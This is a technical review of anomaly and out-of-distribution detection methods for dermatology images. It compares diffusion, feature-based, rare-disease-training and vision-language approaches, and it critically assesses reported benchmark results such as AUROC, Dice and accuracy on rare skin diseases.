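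Moradi, Grasso and colleagues (2025) argue in *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* that no single noise level can both erase anomalies and keep fine normal detail, especially if the anomalies are faint. Choosing a good level also requires some idea of what the anomalies look like, which an unsupervised detector is not supposed to need. They describe one workaround that uses a separate pretrained network to measure how much each image differs from the normal set, then adds more noise to images that differ more.

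Large lesions are harder to obscure with random noise because the noise varies from pixel to pixel and averages out over a wide area. A big dark shape remains visible long after small dots have vanished. AnoDDPM, a detector designed for brain scans, therefore uses simplex noise, which forms larger, cloud-like patches.

In Cai and colleagues' tests, simplex noise raised AnoDDPM's AUROC from 0.523 to 0.794 on one chest X-ray dataset but lowered it from 0.731 to 0.667 on the ISIC 2018 skin images. The plain autoencoder scored higher than both versions on the skin images. Cai and colleagues think the noise erases only anomalies that resemble it. Noise can cover a cloudy area in a lung, but a melanoma differs from a nevus in colour, border and internal structure.

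AnoDDPM also requires a lot of computation. It has 132 million parameters, compared with 2.35 million for the autoencoder, and it has to run its network again for each denoising step. According to Moradi and colleagues, detectors of this kind use up to 500 steps.

### SANO

Score-based anomaly localization (*SANO*; Gonzalez-Jimenez, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient of log p(x), which a diffusion model learns, to find anomalies in a photograph. It does not add or remove any noise when it examines the photograph. For each pixel value, the gradient is how quickly the log-likelihood would rise or fall if that value changed. A large gradient suggests that the pixel does not fit the image around it.

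The program runs the network once and sums the squared gradients for red, green and blue at each pixel. It blurs the resulting map slightly so that isolated pixels matter less. The blurred map shows where an image looks abnormal.

The team trained SANO on 5,589 photographs of healthy hands without jewelry from the public dataset 11k Hands. They first tested it on finding jewelry on other people's hands in the same dataset. They then tested the same model, without retraining, on hospital photographs of 131 patients with hand eczema, in which a dermatologist had outlined the affected skin. They changed the green background of the hospital photographs to white to match the training images.

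The table compares SANO with a plain autoencoder and the vector-quantized VAE (VQ-VAE), a variant that builds images from a fixed set of codes. The Dice score measures how much the marked area overlaps the correct one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Method | Jewelry AUROC | Jewelry Dice | Eczema AUROC | Eczema Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.946 | 0.231 | 0.641 | 0.151 |
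| VQ-VAE | 0.946 | 0.448 | 0.819 | 0.280 |
| SANO | 0.963 | 0.551 | 0.912 | 0.358 |

SANO handled the change of camera and setting best. The autoencoders were sensitive to small shifts between the photographs and their reconstructions. SANO avoids this problem because it does not reconstruct images.

These AUROCs are calculated per pixel, not per patient, which makes them look better than they are. Jewelry covered only 0.49% of the test pixels, or about 320 in a 256 by 256 image. A detector that wrongly marked 1% of the remaining pixels would mark about 650, twice as many as the jewelry covers, with hardly any effect on the AUROC. Cai and colleagues leave out pixel-level AUROC for this reason. The Dice score of 0.358 is more realistic. If SANO and the dermatologist marked areas of equal size, only about 36% of each area would overlap.

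Every hospital image showed eczema, so the test cannot measure how often SANO would raise a false alarm on healthy hands at the clinic. The team also used half of the eczema images to choose the threshold for marking a pixel as anomalous. In an earlier paper, also titled *SANO*, Gonzalez-Jimenez, Lionetti and colleagues set a threshold from healthy hands alone, at three standard deviations of the gradients in the training data. That threshold gave a Dice score of 0.559 for jewelry, compared with 0.618 for one tuned on images with jewelry. A usable threshold did not require examples of the anomaly, at least for rings and bracelets.

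This method may work better for eczema than for a smooth tumour. In the calculation with neighbouring pixels, smaller differences between pixels give a higher likelihood and smaller gradients. Such a model would give a rough, scaly patch a high anomaly score but could score a smooth lump lower than ordinary skin. Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues did not test SANO on skin cancers.

### Newer single-step and text-guided methods

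Moradi and colleagues' detector, RADAR, also avoids reconstruction. It adds the smallest possible amount of noise, a single step out of 1,000, and has the network predict that noise. For a normal image, the prediction should look like ordinary random noise. In an abnormal area, the network has never learned what to subtract, so the prediction shows visible structure. RADAR detects edges in the predicted noise and summarises them in two numbers, one for the whole image and one for the most unusual small window. A simple one-class classifier then checks whether the two numbers fit the normal set.

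The team tested RADAR on images of 3D-printed material and ceramic tiles, with no medical images. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of defects found:

| Method | 3D prints | Tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion model with reconstruction | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| AnoDDPM | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Best older statistical method | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| RADAR | 0.85 | 0.67 |

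The reconstruction methods failed badly on the 3D prints, where the defects were about as bright as the normal material. They may have similar trouble with pink lesions on pink skin. RADAR handled the same images well but still missed about half of the defective tiles. The RADAR paper describes the method as real-time but gives no running times.

A different use of diffusion-era image generators appeared in November 2026. *Segment What It Can Draw* (2026) describes a way to outline skin lesions by asking a text-to-image generator for pictures of lesions and of healthy skin. The program averages the features of each group into two prototypes, P for lesions and N for healthy skin, and scores each patch x of a real photograph with

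(x − (P + N) ÷ 2) · (P − N)

The score is positive when the patch is closer to the lesion prototype. Generated pictures do not look exactly like dermoscopic ones, so the program then builds new prototypes from the highest-scoring 20% and lowest-scoring 50% of patches in each photograph from an unlabelled set.

This method needs no hand-drawn outlines, but the user specifies what the generator should look for, so it is not anomaly detection in the usual sense. It can separate a lesion from the surrounding skin, which could help a detector ignore the background, but it cannot distinguish a rare cancer from an ordinary mole.

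## Detectors built on image features and classifiers

Engineers can start from a network trained for another task, usually classifying skin diseases, instead of training a model to reproduce images. They then measure how unusual the network's outputs or internal features are for a new image. This avoids some problems of comparing pixels, because a classifier learns to ignore details, such as stray hairs, that don't help distinguish diseases. However, the classifier needs a diagnosis for every training image, and it may also ignore details that would have revealed a disease it wasn't trained on.

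### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score uses the highest softmax probability. If p(c|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to disease c for image x, then

anomaly score = 1 − max over c of p(c|x)

The hypothetical squamous cell carcinoma that a classifier called 93.6% nevus would score just 0.064. An image with three equal probabilities would score 0.667.

A variant, the energy score, uses the raw scores before the softmax divides them by their total:

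energy = −ln( sum of e^(raw score) over all known diseases )

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07, while −1, −4 and −5 give 0.93, even though both sets produce the same softmax output.

Most entrants in the ISIC 2019 challenge relied on softmax outputs to find the unknown class. Nunnari, Alam and Sonntag, in *Anomaly detection for skin lesion images using replicator neural networks*, went through the ten best entries and the methods behind them. Five of the teams show the range:

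| Team | How it identified unknown images | Unknown images caught | Familiar images correctly left alone | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAISYLab | Ninth class, trained on 2,334 extra images | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.808 |
| BITDeeper | Combined outputs of two kinds of classifier | 39.0% | 81.0% | 0.705 |
| SYSU-MIA-Group | Entropy of the softmax output | 27.2% | 92.0% | 0.600 |
| DysionAI | Softmax threshold | 17.9% | 94.6% | 0.562 |
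| MH team | Thresholds on softmax statistics | 11.8% | 96.1% | 0.556 |

DAISYLab caught almost none of the unknown images, yet it ranked them better than any other team in the top ten. Its model gave unknown images higher scores for the ninth class than it gave familiar ones, but rarely high enough to assign them to that class. With a lower threshold, it would have caught many more. The extra images, which included healthy skin, probably helped with the ranking, although another team that used outside data reached only 0.551.

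### Mahalanobis distance

A classifier's last layers turn each image into a list of features, and images of the same disease tend to form a cluster. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image lies from the nearest cluster, taking the cluster's shape into account:

distance = min over c of √( (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) )

Here f(x) is the feature list for image x, μ_c is the average feature list for disease c, and Σ_c is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary individually and together.

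Suppose nevi have two unrelated features, both averaging 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Lesions at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same ordinary distance from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance is 1 for (2, 0), because nevi often vary that much in the first feature, and 4 for (0, 2), because that much variation in the second feature would be very unusual.

The formula assumes that each disease forms a single cloud with a bell-shaped spread. But melanomas might form two clusters, with pigmented ones near −3 on some feature and pink ones near +3. The average would then be 0 and the standard deviation about 3. A strange lesion at 0, where no melanoma lies, would get a distance of 0, while typical melanomas would get about 1.

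### DeepIF

Li, Lu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* that lesions of the same disease vary too much for a single cluster to describe them. Their detector, DeepIF, replaces the Mahalanobis distance with an isolation forest, which makes no assumption about cluster shape.

To build one tree of the forest, the program picks a random feature and a random cut-off between that feature's lowest and highest values. It splits the training images at the cut-off and repeats the process within each group. An image with extreme or isolated values soon ends up alone, so its path from the top of the tree to its final group is short. An image in a dense cluster takes many more cuts to separate from the others.

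DeepIF builds 200 trees for each known disease and converts the average path length into a normality score:

normality = 0.5 − 2^(−average path for this image ÷ average path for training images)

An image with an average path length scores 0, one with half that length scores about −0.21, and one with twice that length scores 0.25. DeepIF keeps the highest normality score from any disease's forest, so an image counts as familiar if it fits at least one disease.

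Li and colleagues trained a classifier on seven diagnoses, left out the eighth, and tested whether DeepIF would flag it. They did this eight times, leaving out a different diagnosis each time. They call the dataset HAM10000, but its 25,331 images and eight diagnoses match the ISIC 2019 training set. The table gives the AUROC for each missing diagnosis:

| Missing diagnosis | DeepIF | Mahalanobis | VAE | Learned confidence |
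|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.692 | 0.611 | 0.565 | 0.625 |
| Nevus | 0.631 | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.438 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.754 | 0.570 | 0.529 | 0.824 |
| Actinic keratosis | 0.694 | 0.551 | 0.515 | 0.791 |
| Benign keratosis | 0.699 | 0.613 | 0.515 | 0.738 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.746 | 0.544 | 0.523 | 0.697 |
| Vascular lesion | 0.748 | 0.599 | 0.516 | 0.481 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 0.761 | 0.576 | 0.534 | 0.832 |
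| Reported mean | 0.714 | 0.577 | 0.532 | 0.678 |

The "learned confidence" method trains the classifier to estimate its own reliability. It beat DeepIF on four of the eight diagnoses, including two cancers, but did worse than random guessing on nevi and vascular lesions. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on the diseases it was trained on from 90.3% to 86.1%, whereas DeepIF leaves the classifier unchanged.

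The VAE was barely better than guessing, although Lu and Xu's VAE, trained only on nevi, separated melanomas from nevi with an AUROC of 0.862. A VAE that must also learn to reproduce carcinomas, keratoses and blood-vessel lesions is much less likely to reproduce a melanoma poorly. The VAE's results for actinic and benign keratosis are identical to four decimal places on every measure, which suggests a copying error.

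DeepIF detects far more lesions with unfamiliar diagnoses than the Mahalanobis distance does, but it still misses most of them. At the threshold that leaves 95% of familiar images unflagged, DeepIF flags about 20% of the lesions whose diagnosis was left out of training, compared with 7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

### Rare skin diseases as training examples

Roy and colleagues tested these ideas on a much wider range of diseases. They used 26 familiar conditions, including acne, eczema, psoriasis and melanoma, and 199 rare ones, including chilblains and leprosy. None of the 65 rare conditions in the test set appeared in training or tuning. The detector had to separate 937 rare cases from 1,192 familiar ones.

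Each case had one to six photographs. The network computed features for each photograph, averaged them across the case and reduced the average to 512 numbers. A softmax layer then turned those numbers into probabilities.

#### Why the Mahalanobis distance did badly

Without any rare cases in training, the highest softmax probability gave an AUROC of 0.721 and the Mahalanobis distance gave 0.681. Roy and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis distance's lower score to a shortage of data. Describing the distribution of one disease's image features in 512 dimensions takes 512 averages and a 512 × 512 covariance matrix, more than 260,000 numbers in all. But a condition with 100 cases in the full dataset had about 80 for training.

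Li and colleagues instead thought the clouds had the wrong shape, but both explanations could be true. Roy and colleagues note that the Mahalanobis distance works well on most public benchmarks, where every class has a similar number of images. In a clinic, some skin diseases are much more common than others.

#### One abstention class per rare disease

One way to use rare cases in training is outlier exposure, which teaches the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the familiar diseases when it receives a rare case. Another is to add a single "reject" class for all rare cases, but that class would have to include insect bites, tattoos, chilblains and varicose veins, which share few visual features.

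Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 rare training diseases its own abstention class, even if it had only one or two cases. Nobody expects the classifier to diagnose these diseases. The anomaly score is the total probability of all the abstention classes:

anomaly score = sum of p(c|x) over the 68 rare training diseases

A case of an unseen disease might get probabilities of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.18 for three of the rare diseases, with the other 0.35 spread over familiar ones. No single rare disease has a high probability, but the three add up to an anomaly score of 0.65.

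To encourage this behaviour, the team designed the hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) loss, which has a fine term and a coarse term:

loss = −ln p(correct disease) + λ × ( −ln p(correct group) )

The two groups are "familiar" and "rare", and λ sets the weight of the coarse term. Suppose the classifier receives an image of angiosarcoma, one of the rare training diseases, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to angiosarcoma and 0.2 to other rare diseases, so the rare group has 0.5 in total. With λ at 0.1, the loss is about 1.27, with 1.20 from the fine term and 0.07 from the weighted coarse term. If that 0.2 had gone to familiar diseases, the fine term would be the same, but the loss would rise to about 1.32. The loss therefore penalises confusing a rare disease with a familiar one more than confusing it with another rare one.

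The table gives the test results. The first six rows are averages over five training runs. Accuracy is the share of familiar cases for which the classifier's top-ranked familiar diagnosis was correct.

| Method | Rare cases in training | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | No | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 | 90.4% | 69.1% |
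| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.729 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| Single reject class | Yes | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 abstention classes, no coarse term | Yes | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 abstention classes with the HOD loss | Yes | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Mixed ensemble of five models | Yes | 0.830 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Splitting up the reject class accounts for most of the improvement over the older methods. The coarse term raises the AUROC by about 0.01 and lowers the false positive rate by seven percentage points, but it also slightly reduces accuracy. Its weight, λ, needs to be small. With λ at 1, the AUROC fell to 0.713 and accuracy to 50.5%, because training then mainly rewarded sorting cases into two groups. Roy and colleagues justify their choice of 0.1 with results on the test diseases, so the figure of 0.794 may be slightly optimistic.

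#### The ensemble

An ensemble averages the anomaly scores of several models, which helps if the models make different mistakes. Roy and colleagues trained 40 models that differed in loss and pretraining images. A search program then added one model at a time to the ensemble, choosing whichever most improved detection of the 66 validation diseases.

All five selected models used the HOD loss. Three were pretrained on a very large set of everyday photographs. The other two were also trained on unlabelled skin images to produce similar descriptions of different photographs of the same case. This mixed ensemble reached 0.830, compared with 0.816 for the best ensemble of five near-identical models.

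On the 64 high-risk test cases, the mixed ensemble had an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.816 for a simpler ensemble with a single reject class. This is encouraging, but with so few cases the sampling error is about ±0.05, and "high risk" does not mean cancer. The mixed ensemble also beat the simpler one in every skin-type group and when the team assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake.

Even the best system would be hard to use as a filter by itself, because its false positive rate was 61.4%. Roy and colleagues do not state whether the rare or the familiar cases count as positive, so the figure could mean either that catching 95% of the rare cases would require flagging 61% of the familiar ones, or that leaving 95% of the familiar cases unflagged would mean missing 61% of the rare ones.

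### Do known rare diseases help with the next one?

Roy and colleagues also varied the number of rare diseases in training and measured detection of the same 65 test diseases:

| Rare diseases in training | Rare cases in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.721 |
| 17 | 230 | 0.731 |
| 34 | 483 | 0.774 |
| 51 | 768 | 0.787 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 0.794 |

The AUROC rose at every step. An anomaly detector that learns from the normal set alone cannot use these 1,111 cases, except to choose its settings or threshold. This is a disadvantage, because most large dermatology services already have such cases in their files. The comparison doesn't measure that disadvantage directly, because the row with no rare diseases reports a classifier trained on diagnoses, and Roy and colleagues did not test a VAE or another generative detector on these photographs.

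Roy and colleagues think adding more diseases that are rare could raise the AUROC further, since they see no plateau. The last two additions raised it by only 0.013 and 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between training runs, so a plateau may be close. The first 17 diseases also made little difference, and a small clinic might not have many more than that.

The rare diseases used in training may not resemble new ones the detector encounters. Roy and colleagues' split partly addresses this concern, because the improvement appeared on diseases missing from training. But diseases with different names can still look alike. The training set included viral exanthem (a rash caused by a virus), diabetic ulcers and angiosarcoma, while the test set included the chickenpox rash, pressure ulcers and Kaposi's sarcoma, which, like angiosarcoma, is a cancer of blood-vessel cells. A harder test would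 remove whole families of disease from training, such as all tumours.

The 225 conditions do not include Merkel cell carcinoma. The team also reports results by risk level instead of by disease, so readers cannot tell whether the model would flag a fast-growing red lump as rare or mistake it for a cyst, one of the 26 familiar conditions.

Engineers who lack rare cases can generate artificial ones. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that combines artificial cases with a model trained on both images and text. The method's added components raised AUROC from 0.703 to 0.733 on Skin40, a collection of skin photographs, and from 0.792 to 0.857 on ISIC-4, a smaller set of diagnoses.

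### A detector that turns lesions into graphs

Feature-based detectors do not have to start from a large pretrained classifier. Xu, Katzke and Müller (2025), in *From Pixels to Graphs*, describe each HAM10000 image with a small graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines. Their best version works as follows:

1. Divide the image into about 20 regions of similar colour.
2. Describe each region by the average, spread and skew of its colours.
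3. Join regions that touch each other.
4. Add one point for the whole lesion and another for the surrounding skin.
5. Train a set of small networks to place the graphs of nevi close to a common centre, and use the distance from that centre as the anomaly score.

With other features included, a graph holds roughly 400 numbers on average, while the original image has 270,000 pixels. Training and testing took one to two minutes per data split, not counting the time to build the graphs.

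Xu and colleagues trained the detector on nevi alone and then added labelled images of the other six diagnoses. For these images the loss uses 1 ÷ distance from the centre, so training pushes them away from it. An image at a distance of 0.5 adds 2 to this part of the loss, and one at a distance of 5 adds 0.2.

| Training images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nevi only | 0.805 |
| Nevi, with labelled anomalies making up 5% of the set | 0.872 |
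| Nevi and all labelled anomalies | 0.914 |

Five per cent is about 280 images, so a modest labelling effort brought a large gain. But the added anomalies had the same six diagnoses as the test anomalies, so only the nevus-only result measures detection of unseen diseases. The other two results measure how well the system recognises diseases it was trained on, which is closer to ordinary classification. Roy and colleagues' gain was different because their training and test diseases did not overlap.

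The nevus-only result also relied on human input, including the dataset's outlines of each lesion. Without the outlines and the two extra points, this detector's AUROC was at best 0.681, while a different graph detector reached 0.720. The figure of 0.805 is the best of many combinations of regions, features and networks, and the team does not describe a separate set of images for choosing among them.

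### P-OCS and a perfect score

*Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 1.000 on skin diseases. The method, P-OCS, first finds the directions in which the features of familiar images vary most. It then splits a new image's features into a main part, which lies along those directions, and a leftover part. It keeps the main part fixed, randomly rotates and stretches the leftover part, and uses the distance the features move as the anomaly score.

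If the random change simply stretched every leftover part by 20%, an image with a leftover part of length 0.5 would move by 0.1, and one of length 5 would move by 1. The score therefore depends largely on how much of an image's feature list the familiar images cannot account for. This is a sensible measure, and the method needs no rare cases or retraining.

The result is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues describe the data only as a dermatological dataset with diverse disease categories. They do not name the dataset or state which diseases were unseen, so the images of those diseases might have differed from the rest in some obvious way. Such differences can greatly affect performance. An autoencoder that Nunnari and colleagues trained on nevi separated skin lesions from everyday photographs with an AUROC of 1.0, but its AUROC for separating nevi from seven other diagnoses was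 about 0.5.

One row of the P-OCS results is also mathematically impossible. For a version with no random changes, it lists an AUROC of 0.998 and a false positive rate of 42% at a true positive rate of 95%. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. A curve that first reaches a 95% true positive rate at a 42% false positive rate can have an area of at most 0.42 × 0.95 + 0.58 × 1, or about 0.98. The method's own formula would give this version an AUROC of 0.5, because with no changes every image moves a distance of zero and gets the same score. The perfect score is not usable evidence until someone repeats the test on named diseases.

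### MARVEL and the average that hides the hard test

*MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026), tested on the ISIC 2019 images, also trains on outliers, but uses everyday photographs instead of rare skin diseases. It represents each image's features as a vector and compares only the vectors' directions, because common diseases tend to have longer vectors. Three classifiers share the features. One trains without adjusting for how common each disease is, and the other two adjust increasingly in favor of the less common ones. A fourth component learns only to separate skin lesions from everyday photographs. The anomaly score averages this component's output with the three classifiers' mean probability for an extra "outlier" class.

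The average AUROC over five kinds of unfamiliar image was 0.872, well above the 0.823 of the next-best method. The separate results vary enormously:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Left unflagged when 95% of familiar images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions with diagnoses left out of training | 0.540 | 94.7% |
| Diabetic foot ulcers | 0.870 | 49.8% |
| Artificially damaged images | 0.964 | 16.3% |
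| Smartphone photographs of skin lesions | 0.988 | 3.5% |
| Everyday photographs | 1.000 | 0% |

MARVEL was little better than guessing on the diagnoses left out of training, flagging about 5% of those lesions and 5% of the familiar ones. The five comparison methods did no better, with AUROCs from 0.447 to 0.534. The near-perfect result on the smartphone collection probably reflects the change of camera more than any change of disease, because that collection contains cancers similar to those in the training set.

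Which diagnoses were left out of training is also unclear. Anudeep and Sundaresan list nevus and melanoma as unseen, but they also list melanoma as known, and squamous cell carcinoma is on neither list. If the unseen lesions were mostly nevi, the test measured whether a model trained largely on cancers and other growths could flag ordinary moles, which is the reverse of what a clinic needs. Of the diagnoses left out of training, nevi were also the hardest for DeepIF to detect.

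The type of outlier used in training may explain part of the gap between MARVEL's 0.540 and Roy and colleagues' 0.794. A model can learn to reject photographs of dogs and furniture without learning anything about how skin diseases differ from one another. The two studies also differ in their images, diseases and networks, so comparing them cannot show whether outlier type matters. Training MARVEL once with everyday photographs and once with rare skin diseases, then testing both versions on the same unseen diagnoses, would isolate the effect.

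## Whether large pretrained models can recognise rare diseases directly

Another approach is to train on far more data, so that fewer diseases are new to the model. Journals and websites have published photographs of Merkel cell carcinoma and hundreds of other rare conditions. A model that learned from them could name the disease, which would help a clinician more than an unexplained flag. A separate anomaly detector might then be unnecessary.

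For direct recognition to work, a large pretrained model must identify rare diseases reliably and flag any lesion that matches no disease it can identify. Tests published in 2026 gave discouraging results on both points, though few used the strongest models.

### How PanDerm learns from unlabelled images

A foundation model is a large network trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe one called PanDerm in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology*. It was trained on about 2.1 million skin images without diagnostic labels, including clinical photographs, dermoscopic images, lesions cropped from whole-body photographs, and microscope images of biopsies.

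Each training step works as follows:

1. The program divides an image into small patches and hides half of them.
2. PanDerm's encoder turns the visible patches into features, and a second network predicts the features of the hidden ones.
3. CLIP, a model already trained on captioned everyday pictures, processes the whole image.
4. The program adjusts PanDerm so that its features for all the patches move closer to CLIP's.

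Before PanDerm can diagnose a lesion, engineers must adapt it using labelled images of every disease it should name. They can add a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on PanDerm's features while the encoder stays fixed, or they can fine-tune the encoder. PanDerm often matched other models with only 10% to 30% of the labelled images, but the finished system is still a classifier with a fixed list of answers.

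PanDerm can help people who already have a diagnosis in mind. In a test covering 128 skin conditions, 37 readers, mostly doctors, gave their three most likely diagnoses with and without its suggestions. They included the correct diagnosis in 54% of cases without PanDerm and 63.4% with it. Yan and colleagues tested about 200 of the more than 1,000 known conditions in total, and acknowledge that these included few rare genetic disorders.

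### Naming a disease from text

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, so it can name a disease without labelled examples. In *Derm1M*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called DermLIP on about a million image-text pairs covering 390 skin conditions.

DermLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Training makes each image's features similar to those of its own caption and unlike those of the other captions in the same batch. DermLIP uses CLIP's training method, which divides each similarity by a number, τ, and applies the softmax to get the probability that each caption belongs to the image. A smaller τ makes small differences in similarity matter more. For example, if an image's similarities to three captions are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and τ is 0.05, the captions get probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Training raises the probability of the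 correct caption for each image and the correct image for each caption.

A user writes a sentence for each candidate disease, such as "This is a dermatological image of melanoma", and the model picks the sentence most similar to the photograph. The user can add Merkel cell carcinoma just by writing another sentence. But somebody has to think of including it, and the model picks the closest sentence even if none fits.

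The best version of DermLIP was right 31.6% of the time on 113 conditions in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of clinical photographs. The table compares this with linear probes trained on the same model's image features:

| Labelled training images used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, only disease names | 31.6% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 36.7% |
| All | 57.0% |

Using disease names worked better than using a handful of labelled photographs, but much worse than using a large set. This favours vision-language models for diseases with very few images, although an accuracy of 31.6% is too low to rely on.

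Larger vision-language models, such as Google's MedGemma, pass the image features to a language model that writes the answer. A clinician can add the patient's history and ask an open question without listing possible diagnoses.

### DermCase

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Rarities*, built DermCase to test such models on difficult cases. They started with 90,849 case reports from 45 dermatology journals and kept those with licences that allow reuse. This left 6,354 cases covering 2,101 conditions, of which 1,277 appear only once. The most frequent diagnosis is basal cell carcinoma, a common cancer, with 86 cases, although the team describes the cases as rare. Journals often publish common diseases when they look unusual.

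Each question gives the patient's age, sex, history and test results, with an average of four images. It doesn't describe the skin, so the model must judge its appearance from the images. More than a third of the images are microscope slides. The models therefore had far more information than an anomaly detector gets from one photograph.

A language model extracted the final diagnosis from each answer and checked whether it meant the same as the published one. To score the differential diagnosis, the list of plausible alternatives, the team used DermLIP's text encoder to measure how similar each disease name in the answer was to each name in the published list, and counted pairs above a threshold as matches. When dermatologists chose which of two diseases was more similar to a third, this measure matched their choice 78% of the time, compared with 53% for a general-purpose text measure.

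A language model then graded the reasoning out of 100. The table shows six of the 22 models tested:

| Model | Correct final diagnosis | Share of published alternatives matched | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 26.1% | 60.7% | 56.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 18.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 19.1% | 17.9% | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.4% | 36.8% | 44.4 |
| MedGemma-4B | 13.0% | 48.8% | 37.6 |
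| InternVL2.5-2B-MPO | 4.3% | 29.0% | 25.9 |

Even the best model got nearly three-quarters of the final diagnoses wrong. LLaVA-1.6 came second on diagnosis but had the lowest reasoning score of all 22 models, so many of its correct answers were poorly supported by its reasoning.

Liu and colleagues contrast MedGemma-4B's 13.0% accuracy on rare diseases with its 71.8% on common conditions. This comparison exaggerates the effect of rarity, because the test on common conditions had only 79 possible answers. Further training on 5,154 of the rare-disease cases raised MedGemma-27B's accuracy on held-out cases by 53% in relative terms. Starting from 26.1%, that would bring it to about 40%.

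All 22 models have openly available weights, and the team did not test any company's flagship model.

#### Knowing about a disease without recognising it

Misreading the images accounted for 27% of the errors in a sample of wrong DermCase answers, the largest share. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, found a similar weakness in MedGemma-4B. The model could describe lupus in detail but labelled nearly every lupus photograph in one test as basal cell carcinoma.

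The image features contained at least some of the information needed to recognise the diseases. MedGemma's image encoder, used alone to match photographs to disease names, was on average 10 percentage points more accurate than the full model. On a set of neglected tropical diseases photographed in West Africa, the full model scored 13.4% and the encoder 26.5%. A linear probe trained on eight labelled images per disease reached 38.8%. When the probe picked five candidates and the full model chose among them, accuracy rose to 42.1%.

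### SkinGPT-X

SkinGPT-X also combines a shortlist with a language model. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SkinGPT-X*, describe these steps:

1. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, describes the lesion.
2. A fine-tuned PanDerm lists the five most probable diseases.
3. The program looks up those diseases in a dermatology handbook and retrieves the five past cases with the most similar PanDerm features.
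4. A language model reviews all of this, along with guidelines it has written from earlier cases, and picks one of the five diseases.

The team tested it on 564 images of eight rare diseases:

| Disease | Images |
|---|---|
| Merkel cell carcinoma | 115 |
| Generalized pustular psoriasis | 110 |
| Behçet's disease | 81 |
| Blue rubber bleb nevus syndrome | 73 |
| Dermatofibrosarcoma protuberans | 59 |
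| Gorlin syndrome | 58 |
| Epithelioid sarcoma | 46 |
| Cryopyrin-associated periodic syndrome | 22 |

Chen and colleagues compared SkinGPT-X with MedGemma, Hulu-Med, Qwen3-VL and a fine-tuned PanDerm. SkinGPT-X came first on every measure, with reported gains of 9.8 percentage points in accuracy, 7.1 in weighted F1 and 10 in Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They plot the scores but give numbers only for the gains, so it is hard to judge how often the system was right.

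These diseases were in the training data. A third of the images went into training, which would be about 38 of the Merkel cell carcinomas if the team split each disease in the same proportion. The experiment therefore suggests that a few dozen labelled images can be useful, but it does not show that a model can name a disease without them.

Every test image also showed one of the eight diseases, so SkinGPT-X never had to distinguish a Merkel cell carcinoma from a harmless cyst. If a patient had a ninth disease, the system would diagnose one of the eight instead. Adding cases of that disease to the system's memory would not help unless engineers also retrained PanDerm to include it among the candidates.

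### Commercial models in 2026

Commercial models have broader training, but their results on realistic photographs are also weak. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,811 cases that hospital doctors had sent to dermatologists. From the images alone, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the correct diagnosis among its top three in 24.7% of these cases, compared with 42.3% on DermNet, a public collection. MedGemma-4B, the best open model in the study, scored 13.4% on the hospital cases and 26.6% on DermNet.

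Adding the referring doctor's note raised GPT-4.1's figure to 38.9%. Some of that improvement came from diagnoses the doctor suggested, as GPT-4.1 reached 46.6% when the note proposed one and 32.2% when it did not.

The newest results for flagship models come from Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*. In February and March 2026, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 656 photographs of biopsied lesions and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. They counted an answer as a cancer warning if any of the three was a cancer. By that rule, ChatGPT correctly gave no warning for 42.5% of the 485 benign lesions and Gemini for only 22.9%, so Gemini would have raised about 374 false alarms.

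The rule is harsh, since a careful doctor might also list a cancer as the third possible diagnosis. Still, models that behave this way could catch a rare tumour without recognising it, because they suggest cancer so often. They would also cause a great many unnecessary referrals.

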